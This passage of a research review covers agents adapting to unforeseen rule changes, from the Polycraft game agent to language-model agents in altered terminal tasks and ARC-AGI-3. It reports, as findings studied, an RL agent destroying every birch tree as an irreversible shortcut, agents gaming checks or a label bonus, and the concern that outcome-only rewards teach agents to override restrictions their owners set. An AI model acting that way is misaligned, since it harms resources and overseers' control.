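- The vision model compresses small patches of each image and tries to reconstruct them. It has trained only on normal scenes, so a large error suggests something new.

Goel and colleagues classify changes by their effect on the agent's plans. A prohibitive change keeps the agent from finding a working plan until it learns something new, and an obstructive change makes an action fail. A beneficial change allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance does not help. A change's class depends on the agent, because a failed action matters only if the agent needs it.

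#### When birch trees give no rubber

In one test, birch trees appear among the familiar oaks. The agent can collect rubber from oaks but not from birches, and it cannot know this in advance.

If the plan happens to use an oak, nothing goes wrong. If it uses a birch, the agent attaches a tap, tries to collect rubber and gets none. The goal manager detects the failure because the expected rubber is missing. Since none of the expected effects occurred, the architecture treats the action itself as broken. It has five possible responses:

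1. Record that the action has no effect, and make a new plan.
2. Repeat the action in case the failure was a fluke.
3. Look for a missing condition, such as holding a tool.
4. Try related actions, or the same action on related objects.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find another way to continue.

The fourth response could find the solution, which is to try an oak. But to save time, the designers made the agent skip the third and fourth responses for any action that involves more than one object, and collecting rubber involves both a tap and a tree. The version without reinforcement learning therefore gives up.

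The reinforcement learner is rewarded for reaching a state from which the planner can complete the task. It learned to chop down every birch, which left the planner with only oaks. This solved the problem without the agent having to learn that birches give no rubber. It also destroyed trees that might have had other uses, and the reward included no penalty for this. Goel and colleagues warn that where actions are irreversible and the environment does not reset, such exploration could eliminate every solution.

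An agent can also gain the missing experience by luck. In another test, the agent has to break the tap to get rubber, which it normally never tries. But sometimes the rival chops down the tree first. The agent then breaks the tap to move it to another tree, unexpectedly receives rubber, and adds this effect to its knowledge base.

#### Scores

The full evaluation used 288 changes, 216 of which the developers knew about during development. It tested each change in three tournaments of 50 games, introducing the change after 5 to 20 games. "Relative score" is the agent's average score after the change, divided by the normal score of an ordinary planner that does not try to handle changes.

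| Version | Tournaments with correct detection | Tournaments with a false alarm | Relative score | Games in which it made the pogo stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic components only | 83.3% | 3.2% | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| With agent model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 2.3% | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| Detection by vision only | 56.6% | 34.1% | – | – |

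The ordinary planner scored within 15% of the new agent before the changes and much worse afterwards. Goel and colleagues leave its later score out of their overall results, so the table does not show how much of the new agent's performance came from handling the changes and how much came from the changes doing little harm.

The version with both additions was the best at detecting changes but the worst at completing the task. Goel and colleagues suggest that the two additions interfered with each other. When the reinforcement learner explored, other characters reacted to its actions. The agent model then flagged their behaviour as new, which led to more exploration. However, they ran each version only once because of the cost, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

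Adding reinforcement learning raised the overall completion rate by only about two percentage points. In a separate test with four changes designed so that no other component could solve them, it raised the average completion rate from about 2% to 28%.

False alarms also accumulate over a tournament. In 150 games without any change, the version with the agent model raised a false alarm in three, or 2%. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a 50-game tournament is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Two of the three tournaments contained at least one.

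The symbolic version's detection and completion rates also differed by type of change. When familiar characters gained new behaviours, it detected the change correctly in 61% of tournaments but completed the task in 94% of games. When the change affected the whole environment, such as wind that altered how players moved, it detected the change correctly in 92% of tournaments but completed the task in only 41% of games.

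One undetected change was a rival that started mining diamonds early. The agent coped by accident, because its own plan already mined them first.

### Deep reinforcement learning that keeps training

Instead of using a special architecture, designers can let a deep reinforcement learning agent keep training after the rules change. This approach doesn't require a list of possible failures, but the agent's neural network can forget what it learned earlier or become less able to learn.

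Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new data damages what a network learned from old data. Suppose a small network predicts the number of cars a green light will clear as w + v × s, where s is 1 when there is snow and 0 otherwise. The correct number is 10 on a dry road, and the network starts with w = 10 and v = 0. Snow then reduces that number to 6. The network could represent both rules by keeping w at 10 and changing v to −4.

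But if the network trains only on snowy days, the data show only that the sum w + v is too high. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers both numbers equally, to w = 8 and v = −2. The prediction for snowy days is now correct, but when the snow melts, the network predicts 8 cars instead of 10.

Mixing stored data from dry days into the training would prevent this. Lorang, Goel and colleagues argue in *Speeding-up Continual Learning through Information Gains in Novel Experiences* that keeping such data is unrealistic for devices with little storage. Goel and colleagues' architecture instead avoids the problem by storing the policy it learns for each broken action separately, but it must then select which policy to use.

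Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. One cause is units that get stuck at zero. Many networks contain units that output max(0, z), where z depends on the unit's inputs and weights. If training pushes z below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect, so gradient descent stops updating them. As more units get stuck, less of the network is available for learning the next set of rules.

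A tournament with one permanent rule change can miss forgetting, which becomes visible only when the old rules return, and loss of plasticity, which may appear only after many changes.

Deep reinforcement learning also needs far more experience than these tests provide. Lorang and colleagues cite OpenAI's robotic hand, which trained in simulation for the equivalent of 10,000 years and then solved a fully scrambled Rubik's cube 20% of the time. In a Polycraft tournament, the agent plays between 30 and 45 games after the change. This may be why two of the first three teams that Kejriwal and Thomas evaluated did not use reinforcement learning.

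One way to reduce the need for data is to learn from failures. Lorang and colleagues combine a planner with a reinforcement learner that uses hindsight relabelling, treating whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the aim. In their example, an agent looking for a way to cut wood accidentally discovers that an object holds more water than usual. The discovery doesn't help it cut wood, but would help if something later caught fire. Each new policy also starts from the weights of the previous one, so earlier changes can speed up later learning, as antifragility requires. They report that their method needed much less experience than earlier hybrid methods in a test with three changes. But the policy network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so they had to reserve spare ones for future objects and actions.

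Agents can also adapt to new rules by training on simulated games. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes an agent that learns a game's rules as a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the relations between them. It uses the graph to detect when someone introduces a house rule, then retrains its policy on games simulated under the new rules. The agent needs fewer real games to adapt, but errors in the revised graph make this training less useful.

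### Adding expert knowledge with an ontology

OntoDeM, the system in Ghanadbashi's thesis, gives a reinforcement learning agent knowledge that it would otherwise need many trials to learn. Experts write an ontology for each application, with rules that the agent can apply at all three stages of a decision.

In observation modelling, the rules fill in or replace data. If a stationary car's waiting time is missing, the traffic controller uses the time the light has been in its current phase. This estimate is about right for a car that arrived as the light turned red, but too high for one that has just stopped.

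The system can also replace a reading that is far from the expected value. For example, it can replace an unusual queue length at 7 a.m. on a Saturday with the average from earlier Saturday mornings. This works well when the sensor is faulty, but a crash could also produce an unusual reading, and replacing it would remove the evidence of an unforeseen event.

In goal selection, OntoDeM looks for a reward outside its usual range, a large difference between successive states, or the appearance of something important, such as an ambulance. It then looks for a suitable goal on a prepared list. If there is none, it creates the goal of returning to a familiar state, with the reward

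R′ = 1 ÷ |Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ|,

where V is a number that summarises the state and t is the current step.

Taken literally, this formula rewards a lack of change. Suppose V is the number of waiting cars. If a crash raises V from 10 to 30 in one step, the reward is 0.05. If the jam then grows by only one car, the reward rises to 1. Clearing 20 cars in one step would earn only 0.05. In the traffic experiment, Ghanadbashi interprets the goal more sensibly, as getting the cars on the congested road to move forward, based on a written rule about congestion rather than the formula.

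In action selection, the rules exclude impossible or unsafe actions, such as giving a green light to conflicting directions, and rank the rest by priority.

#### Results in four applications

Ghanadbashi first tested OntoDeM on an artificial grid of 16 junctions, adding it to three standard learning algorithms. Averaged over the algorithms and three kinds of priority vehicle, waiting times fell by 40% to 79%, depending on the scenario. Individual results ranged from a 99% reduction to an 82% increase, and many differences were not statistically significant. For example, when half the waiting times were hidden, adding OntoDeM to DQN cut the average wait for ambulances by 64%, but with only 10 runs this could easily have been chance (p = 0.21).

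In a more realistic simulation of central Dublin, the gains were smaller but statistically significant. The table shows these results alongside two from edge computing, where an agent decides which of ten nearby servers should process tasks from people's devices. The ranges cover three levels of difficulty.

| Simulation | What the rules add | Result compared with ordinary reinforcement learning |
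|---|---|---|
| Dublin, half of waiting times hidden | Estimates of the missing times | Average wait down 13% |
| Dublin, priority vehicles | An order of importance for vehicles | Average wait down 9% for all vehicles and about 11% for ambulances |
| Dublin, road closed by an accident | Which actions to explore first | Average wait down 13% |
| Edge computing | Never choose a server that is too far away | Tasks processed up 14–18% |
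| Edge computing | Never choose a server that is full | Tasks processed up 7–9%, failures from delay down 69–77% |

Ghanadbashi also reports improvements in the other two applications, a factory scheduler with unreliable data about its machines and a heating controller with noisy temperature readings. The heating tests used only the method that replaces noisy readings, and the scheduling tests used inferred machine data and rewards derived from the ontology. Ghanadbashi tested the method for generating a new goal when none on the list fits only on the artificial traffic grid. OntoDeM did better than the ordinary algorithms when congestion occurred on that grid, but by less than in the more complex scenarios.

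#### Expert rules and fair comparisons

Much of the improvement may come from the content of the rules rather than the use of an ontology. An ordinary agent has to learn by trial and error not to send tasks to a full server, whereas OntoDeM starts with a rule against it. Likewise, the comparison agent in the traffic tests has no incentive to favour ambulances, because its reward does not distinguish between vehicles.

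A fairer test would give the ordinary agent the same information in a simpler form, such as a larger penalty for delaying ambulances and a list of unavailable servers. If that agent then did as well as OntoDeM, OntoDeM's advantage would come from the expert knowledge. That knowledge is still valuable, but how valuable depends on whether the experts thought of the right things.

The ambulance is the clearest case of an event that someone foresaw. One of the rules gives a road with a waiting ambulance priority over a road with ordinary cars, so both the event and the right response were anticipated, and only the timing is unexpected. A march through the junction would be a better test, because it would show what OntoDeM does when no expert has written a rule for the event.

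### Events chosen by a designer

SAIL-ON's secrecy avoids part of this problem, because developers cannot write a rule for a change they do not know about. But they do know the general categories of change. Kejriwal and Thomas explain that the organisers published an example generator and periodically released small sets of changes from past evaluations. A concealed change is therefore often a new example of a familiar type.

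Evaluators can also test only changes that the simulator can represent and the agent can take in. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot handle changes that require a new kind of concept or that it cannot sense, such as sound. They give the agent descriptions of objects and characters, which a robot would have to work out from its sensors. An agent built on a language model starts with a much larger vocabulary, but it can still miss what its inputs leave out.

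In *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, Xu (2024) argues that partly open test worlds risk shifting attention from intelligence to problem-specific skills. Xu thinks such worlds are still useful for research if researchers examine the assumptions built into their systems. The Polycraft agent's rule of skipping actions that involve two objects is one such assumption. It saved time in many tests but also prevented the agent from trying an oak instead of a birch.

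Average scores depend heavily on which changes the designers include. The symbolic version of the Polycraft agent completed the task in 64% of games overall, but in about 94% of games where familiar characters behaved in new ways and 41% of games where the change affected the whole environment. Langley hypothesised that agents would recover more easily from changes to objects and their attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. In Polycraft, the agent completed the task in 59% of games with changed attributes and 65% with changed interactions. This does not settle the question, because the designers may have chosen harder attribute changes.

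No similar list exists of the changes an agent will meet in real use, or of how often each will occur, so the 64% is not a forecast. Failures in these tests are easier to interpret. If an agent gives up because one species of tree has stopped producing rubber, it has a weakness however common such trees are, and its designers can trace the failure to a particular rule.

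## Experiments with language-model agents in altered software environments

A language model has much broader knowledge than the Polycraft agent, which planned from a knowledge base about a single game. The model has learned from text about locked folders, missing programs and badly configured servers, so it can often represent a change for which nobody has written a rule. Researchers have altered the software used by agents built on such models to test whether the agents can work out what has changed and act on it.

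### Language models as reinforcement learning agents

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. To turn it into an agent, developers train it further on tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug, and reward it for completing them. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, describe each task as a POMDP. The agent's actions are running commands and sending messages to the user, and its observations are the results of the commands and the user's replies. The reward usually comes from a program that checks the finished work.

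One common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt as

(r − μ) ÷ σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task. *Endless Terminals* (2026) reports that a related method raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 10.7% to 53.3% on tasks it had not practised.

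Many of these agents work in a terminal. The model writes commands, and the harness, which is the software around the model, runs them and returns the output as text. The agent can observe the rest of the computer only through this output. A folder's permissions, for example, stay hidden until the agent lists them or a command fails. The model's weights stay fixed after training, so the agent can adapt only by using what it reads during the current task.

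### How AGNI breaks an assumption

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that alters an environment so that a previously successful strategy stops working. Suppose an agent completes a task by writing a file to the folder /workspace. It assumes that it can write there, although the instructions never said so. AGNI identifies this assumption and makes the folder read-only. The goal and the final check stay the same, and the agent gets no warning. It can still succeed, for example by restoring write access first.

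AGNI uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every stage:

1. **Find an assumption.** GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, it lists what the attempts relied on, such as a writable folder.
2. **Break it.** GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would make an assumption false, edits the environment accordingly, and writes a new solution.
3. **Check the task.** The new solution must pass the final check and the original solution must fail it. GPT-5.5 then attempts the altered task eight times, without access to the new solution, and must succeed at least once.
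4. **Check the behaviour.** Every successful attempt must have dealt with the change. AGNI discards the task if any attempt tried to pass the check without doing the work.

This procedure selects changes that defeat the original solution, so the results measure how well agents cope after their usual approach fails. They cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary software updates would cause such failures.

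### How much performance falls

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of paired tasks, with five attempts at each task. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on 140 pairs based on Endless Terminals, from 63.6% to 37.6% on 118 pairs based on TB-Lite, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on 87 pairs based on Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows the first set. A retry means repeating a failed approach, or trying a minor variation that relies on the same false assumption.

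| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks | Altered runs with a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |

Some models' rankings reversed when the tasks were altered. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, but more than 12 points lower than either on the altered ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed order. Someone who compares models only in an unchanged environment can therefore choose the wrong one for an environment that changes.

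Although AGNI bases its changes on GPT-5.5's attempts, the changes were rarely irrelevant to models that work differently. Across the models and test sets, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on altered tasks used the part of the environment that had changed.

More reasoning before each action often helped. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, with a smaller increase on the original tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about four points lower at high effort.

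#### Telling the agent what has changed

In another version of the test, the instructions stated what had changed but not what to do about it. If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 60% after a change and then reaches 81% with this information, it has recovered 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70%. On the first test set, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost points, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%.

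Most of the loss therefore comes from having to discover the change. The agents may still have noticed it, but an agent that finds out about the read-only folder halfway through has already used some of its 32 turns, whereas one that knows in advance can plan around it from the first command.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a similar effect on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which software tools fail. Messages that identified the problem and listed the available recovery tools raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Part of that gain may come from the list of tools, since it also suggests what to do.

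### Recognising, diagnosing and revising

To find out where agents fail, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' runs on the altered tasks. In the /workspace example, an agent recognises the change when it treats the failed write as unexpected. It diagnoses the change when it works out that the folder is read-only, and it revises its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a new approach.

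GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%, so most of its drop after recognition came at the diagnosis stage.

Two runs by GPT-5.4-mini show the difference. The task was to start a server in the background, and AGNI had blocked nohup, a command that agents often use for this. In one run, the agent read the error log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server without it and confirmed that the server responded. In the other, it kept trying launch commands that included nohup. Since the model succeeded in the first run, its failure in the second was not due to a lack of relevant knowledge.

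Every model succeeded less often when it revised its strategy without first diagnosing the change. Grok-4.20 succeeded in 64% of runs when it revised after a diagnosis, compared with 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

### Evidence that agents overlook

A blocked command produces an error message, but other changes do not. In one AGNI task, the agent had to count the warnings in log files that now used a different text encoding. The usual search ran without errors and found nothing. GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded that the logs contained no warnings.

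Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared how agents using six older models responded to obvious and hidden tool failures. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no deliberate fault, partly because the test software produced errors of its own. Asking the agents to check every result did not improve detection. Models with extra reasoning noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action more often. Both groups recovered about equally well.

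In Kraishan's study, a language-model judge agreed with a human in 85.9% of cases on whether an agent had noticed a problem, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.69. Kappa fell to 0.47 when the labels also distinguished agents that acknowledged an anomaly from those that explained it away. Recognition and diagnosis may be just as hard to tell apart in the AGNI study, where GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models under test. The 23-point difference in diagnosis between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 is large, but small differences between models would mean little. The success rates do not depend on the judge, because fixed scripts check the finished work.

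Agents also overlook their own mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, on software that they had to extend in stages. After a failed stage, the agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time, but they repaired 34 of the 50 errors they did notice. Their main weakness seems to be detecting errors when nothing reports a failure, whereas diagnosis matters more when an error message appears.

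*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs on long tasks. In 68 of them, or 72%, the agent had received information that contradicted its mistaken belief before the error became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. Typically, an agent that made a new plan changed its next action but kept the false belief, so it soon got stuck again. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out cases in which an agent used the evidence and recovered.

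#### Ignoring a ready-made solution

Agents can also overlook opportunities. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. The gap was larger on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email. In 97.5% of runs there, one model, GPT-OSS-120B, saw a description of a command that would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs.

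Engländer and colleagues had another language model check the agents' reasoning for suspicion of files that claimed to contain the answer, which would have been reasonable, and it found no cases. In most cases, the agents never mentioned the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the instructions instead, agents used it much more successfully.

With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B again did better, using the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 11%. When given a file-editing tool, agents completed more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they started editing without looking around first.

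This test is less demanding than AGNI in one respect, because an agent that ignores the added solution can still complete the task in its usual way. In the classification Goel and colleagues used for Polycraft, the added solution is a beneficial change, while AGNI's changes are obstructive or prohibitive. An agent that responds only to failures would miss beneficial changes.

### Training on altered environments

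Singh and colleagues also tested whether training helps, mainly using a small model, Qwen3-8B. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks, and in two of the sets, half the tasks were altered versions made by AGNI. The last column of the table shows success on altered tasks divided by success on the original ones.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap (points) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
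| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks plus altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, ordinary and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| As above, naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

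Ordinary GRPO training raised the success rate by 20.6 points on the original tasks but only 4.0 points on the altered ones, widening the gap between the two rates from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The share of success that survived a change stayed at about a fifth. If a model can overcome the change in one in five of the tasks it has mastered, mastering more tasks will widen the gap even if the model adapts no worse than before.

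Altered environments raised that share to about half and narrowed the gap to around 29 points, with little effect on the original tasks. The benefit was much smaller on TB-Lite, which comes from a different source. Success on altered tasks there rose from 2.7% to 5.0% at best. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on the first test set.

ECHO adds a second objective to GRPO, predicting the text that the terminal will return. According to *ECHO* (2026), this needs no extra practice runs, because every command already produces output to learn from. A model that expects a certain output may more easily notice a different one. This could explain why ECHO did better than GRPO on altered tasks even though it had not trained on any, but Singh and colleagues did not test that explanation.

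#### Naming the purpose of each action

In the last row of the table, the model had to label every command as "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" or "verify". This instruction raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6% when it was added only after training, and to 37.9% when the model was trained with it from the start.

Rewarding particular patterns of labels and commands helped little and sometimes did harm. One version gave the model a small bonus if, after a command failed, it used a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried a new fix. With this bonus, the model used one of these labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success rate on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and more of its commands failed. It had learned to produce the rewarded pattern without necessarily diagnosing the problem.

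#### Training with noise

Chen and colleagues, cited above, made simulated users vague or inconsistent, and made software tools return errors, incomplete results or false information. They added this noise to at most half of the practice runs, and made it harder only when the model did nearly as well with it as without it.

On a set of food-delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B succeeded 21.5% of the time after this training, compared with 16.0% after the same training without noise. Its success rate on clean tasks also rose slightly, from 21.3% to 22.3%. But when every practice run contained noise, success fell to 13.3% on noisy tasks and 14.8% on clean ones, because the model still needed clean runs to learn the tasks themselves.

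Noise and lasting changes can call for opposite responses. If a tool fails at random, trying again is sensible, but if a folder has become read-only, another attempt to write to it will fail too. An agent that sees a single error may not know which situation it is in, so it faces the same trade-off between false alarms and delay as a change detector.

Some attempts at training have failed. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of teaching agents by example to respond to unexpected information, including removing files partway through a task and later restoring them. None made the agents more likely to use the solutions they found.

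### Results from newer models

Later tests include some newer models, though not on AGNI's tasks. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule that changed partway through without warning. The agents could try out made-up cases to learn the rule. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, the highest of the eight models, and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9.

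When the rule stayed the same, the average score rose by 6.2 points. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, so its main difficulty was learning the rule in the first place. Testing more cases did not guarantee a better result, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tested the most cases but scored only 52.9. The four best models ranked in the same order by overall score and by how accurately they identified what had changed.

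Simpler failures may no longer challenge agents much. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) found that Sol and Claude models already completed the tasks in which recovery from a tool failure was possible. The benchmark's instructions supplied the text the agents had to write, so the agents only had to carry out the steps and deal with the fault.

Changes to a whole collection of tools are harder for agents to handle. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six successive versions of a large set of tools, in which some tools disappeared and others split or merged. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, completed 42.3% of tasks, but this figure reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as the changes to the tools. Storing successful procedures for reuse helped at first, but the benefit did not reliably last as the tools changed.

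### When the right response is to stop

Each AGNI task contains one deliberate change and always has a solution. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how agents would cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. The goal also stays fixed, so it is always right for an agent to keep looking for another way to reach it.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on tasks that they could not finish without outside help. In one task, the folder containing the program was read-only and the agent had no permission to change that. In 98.6% of runs, agents collected enough evidence to know they were stuck, after about 7.5 steps on average, but in about a third of runs they continued until they had used all 80 steps. The two GPT-5.6 models always stopped before the limit. Giving agents a tool for requesting human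 help reduced the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%, although in ten runs agents asked for help with a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry.

The same observation can therefore call for different responses. If a folder is read-only by accident, the agent should restore access, but if its owner wants to protect it, the agent should stop and ask. A reward that depends only on the finished work favours restoring access in both cases, so training only on solvable tasks could teach an agent to treat every restriction as an obstacle. Singh and colleagues suggest using AGNI to build environments that test whether agents respect such limits. Even in those environments, the instructions would state the goal, whereas in games such as ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to discover it.

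## Experiments in games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests all three stages of a decision together. The agent has to work out the rules, work out what counts as winning, and then choose actions that win. The official prompt contains only instructions for replying and a statement that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

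The games' technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a format in which the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours at each turn. It then chooses from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that the designers expect anyone to have, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and characters with aims of their own.

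*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of one game, LS20, in which the player has to discover the rules and objective by trying things. The player carries a symbol and has to make it match a target by touching markers that rotate or recolour it, then reach the goal before running out of energy. Refuelling stations restore energy, but each works only once.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add mechanisms and combine them. Finishing a level is the main sign of success, so the first win is the agent's best evidence about the goal. That win may be consistent with several goals, as the rewards in CoinRun were, but an agent that has misread the goal gets stuck on a later level and can then try another guess.

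The agent can't see which rules apply, so even when every object on the grid is visible, the task is partially observable in the sense of the epistemic POMDP. As in dual control, the agent's actions have to both make progress and provide evidence about the rules.

### Scoring

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = (h ÷ a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In official runs, ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the baseline to save money, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. The ratio h ÷ a is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

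Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

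### From under 1% to 100%

The best systems in a 2025 preview competition relied on informed trial and error. The winner used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. At the full launch in March 2026, the leading language models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

The table shows how official scores have changed since then. These scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. The "standard" harness keeps only the notes that a model writes for itself, while the "Provider Adapter" harness also keeps the model's private reasoning.

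| Model | Month (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest standard scores, which ARC Prize announced on December 4. The 97.7% score for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness, though it was presumably the Provider Adapter.

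Smaller models still fail at these games. According to ARC Prize, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on them in October, although it scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of static puzzles in which the agent only has to infer a pattern from examples.

The best models now also learn with less trial and error than people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting and with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI system might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person.

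### Two harnesses as an experiment on memory

A model's weights are fixed during a game, so whatever it learns has to be stored outside them. In the standard harness, the model's visible reply carries over to the next turn but the private reasoning that led to it does not, so the model has to decide what to write down.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly in July. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell and no other text, the model could see at most 42 grids at a time.

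OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The published scores are for both changes together, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

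ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness makes the same two changes for Astra. Its tests at six levels of reasoning effort show how much memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons before each action, but it hardly does with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning between turns. This fits OpenAI's account, since an agent that loses its conclusions has to reach them again every turn, and is more likely to succeed if it reasons for longer. Preserving the reasoning also made the runs cheaper at every setting.

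Oddly, the bottom row shows that Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the game in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With no reasoning, the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points, although there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game probably helps too.

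The model and the games are the same in both columns, so Astra's lower scores in the standard harness cannot be due to a lack of knowledge or skill. Its notes left out things it later needed, so they did not amount to what Subramanian and colleagues call an information state. An agent trained from scratch has to learn what to remember, but Astra could already use the memory that the software was discarding.

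### Credit for the model or the harness

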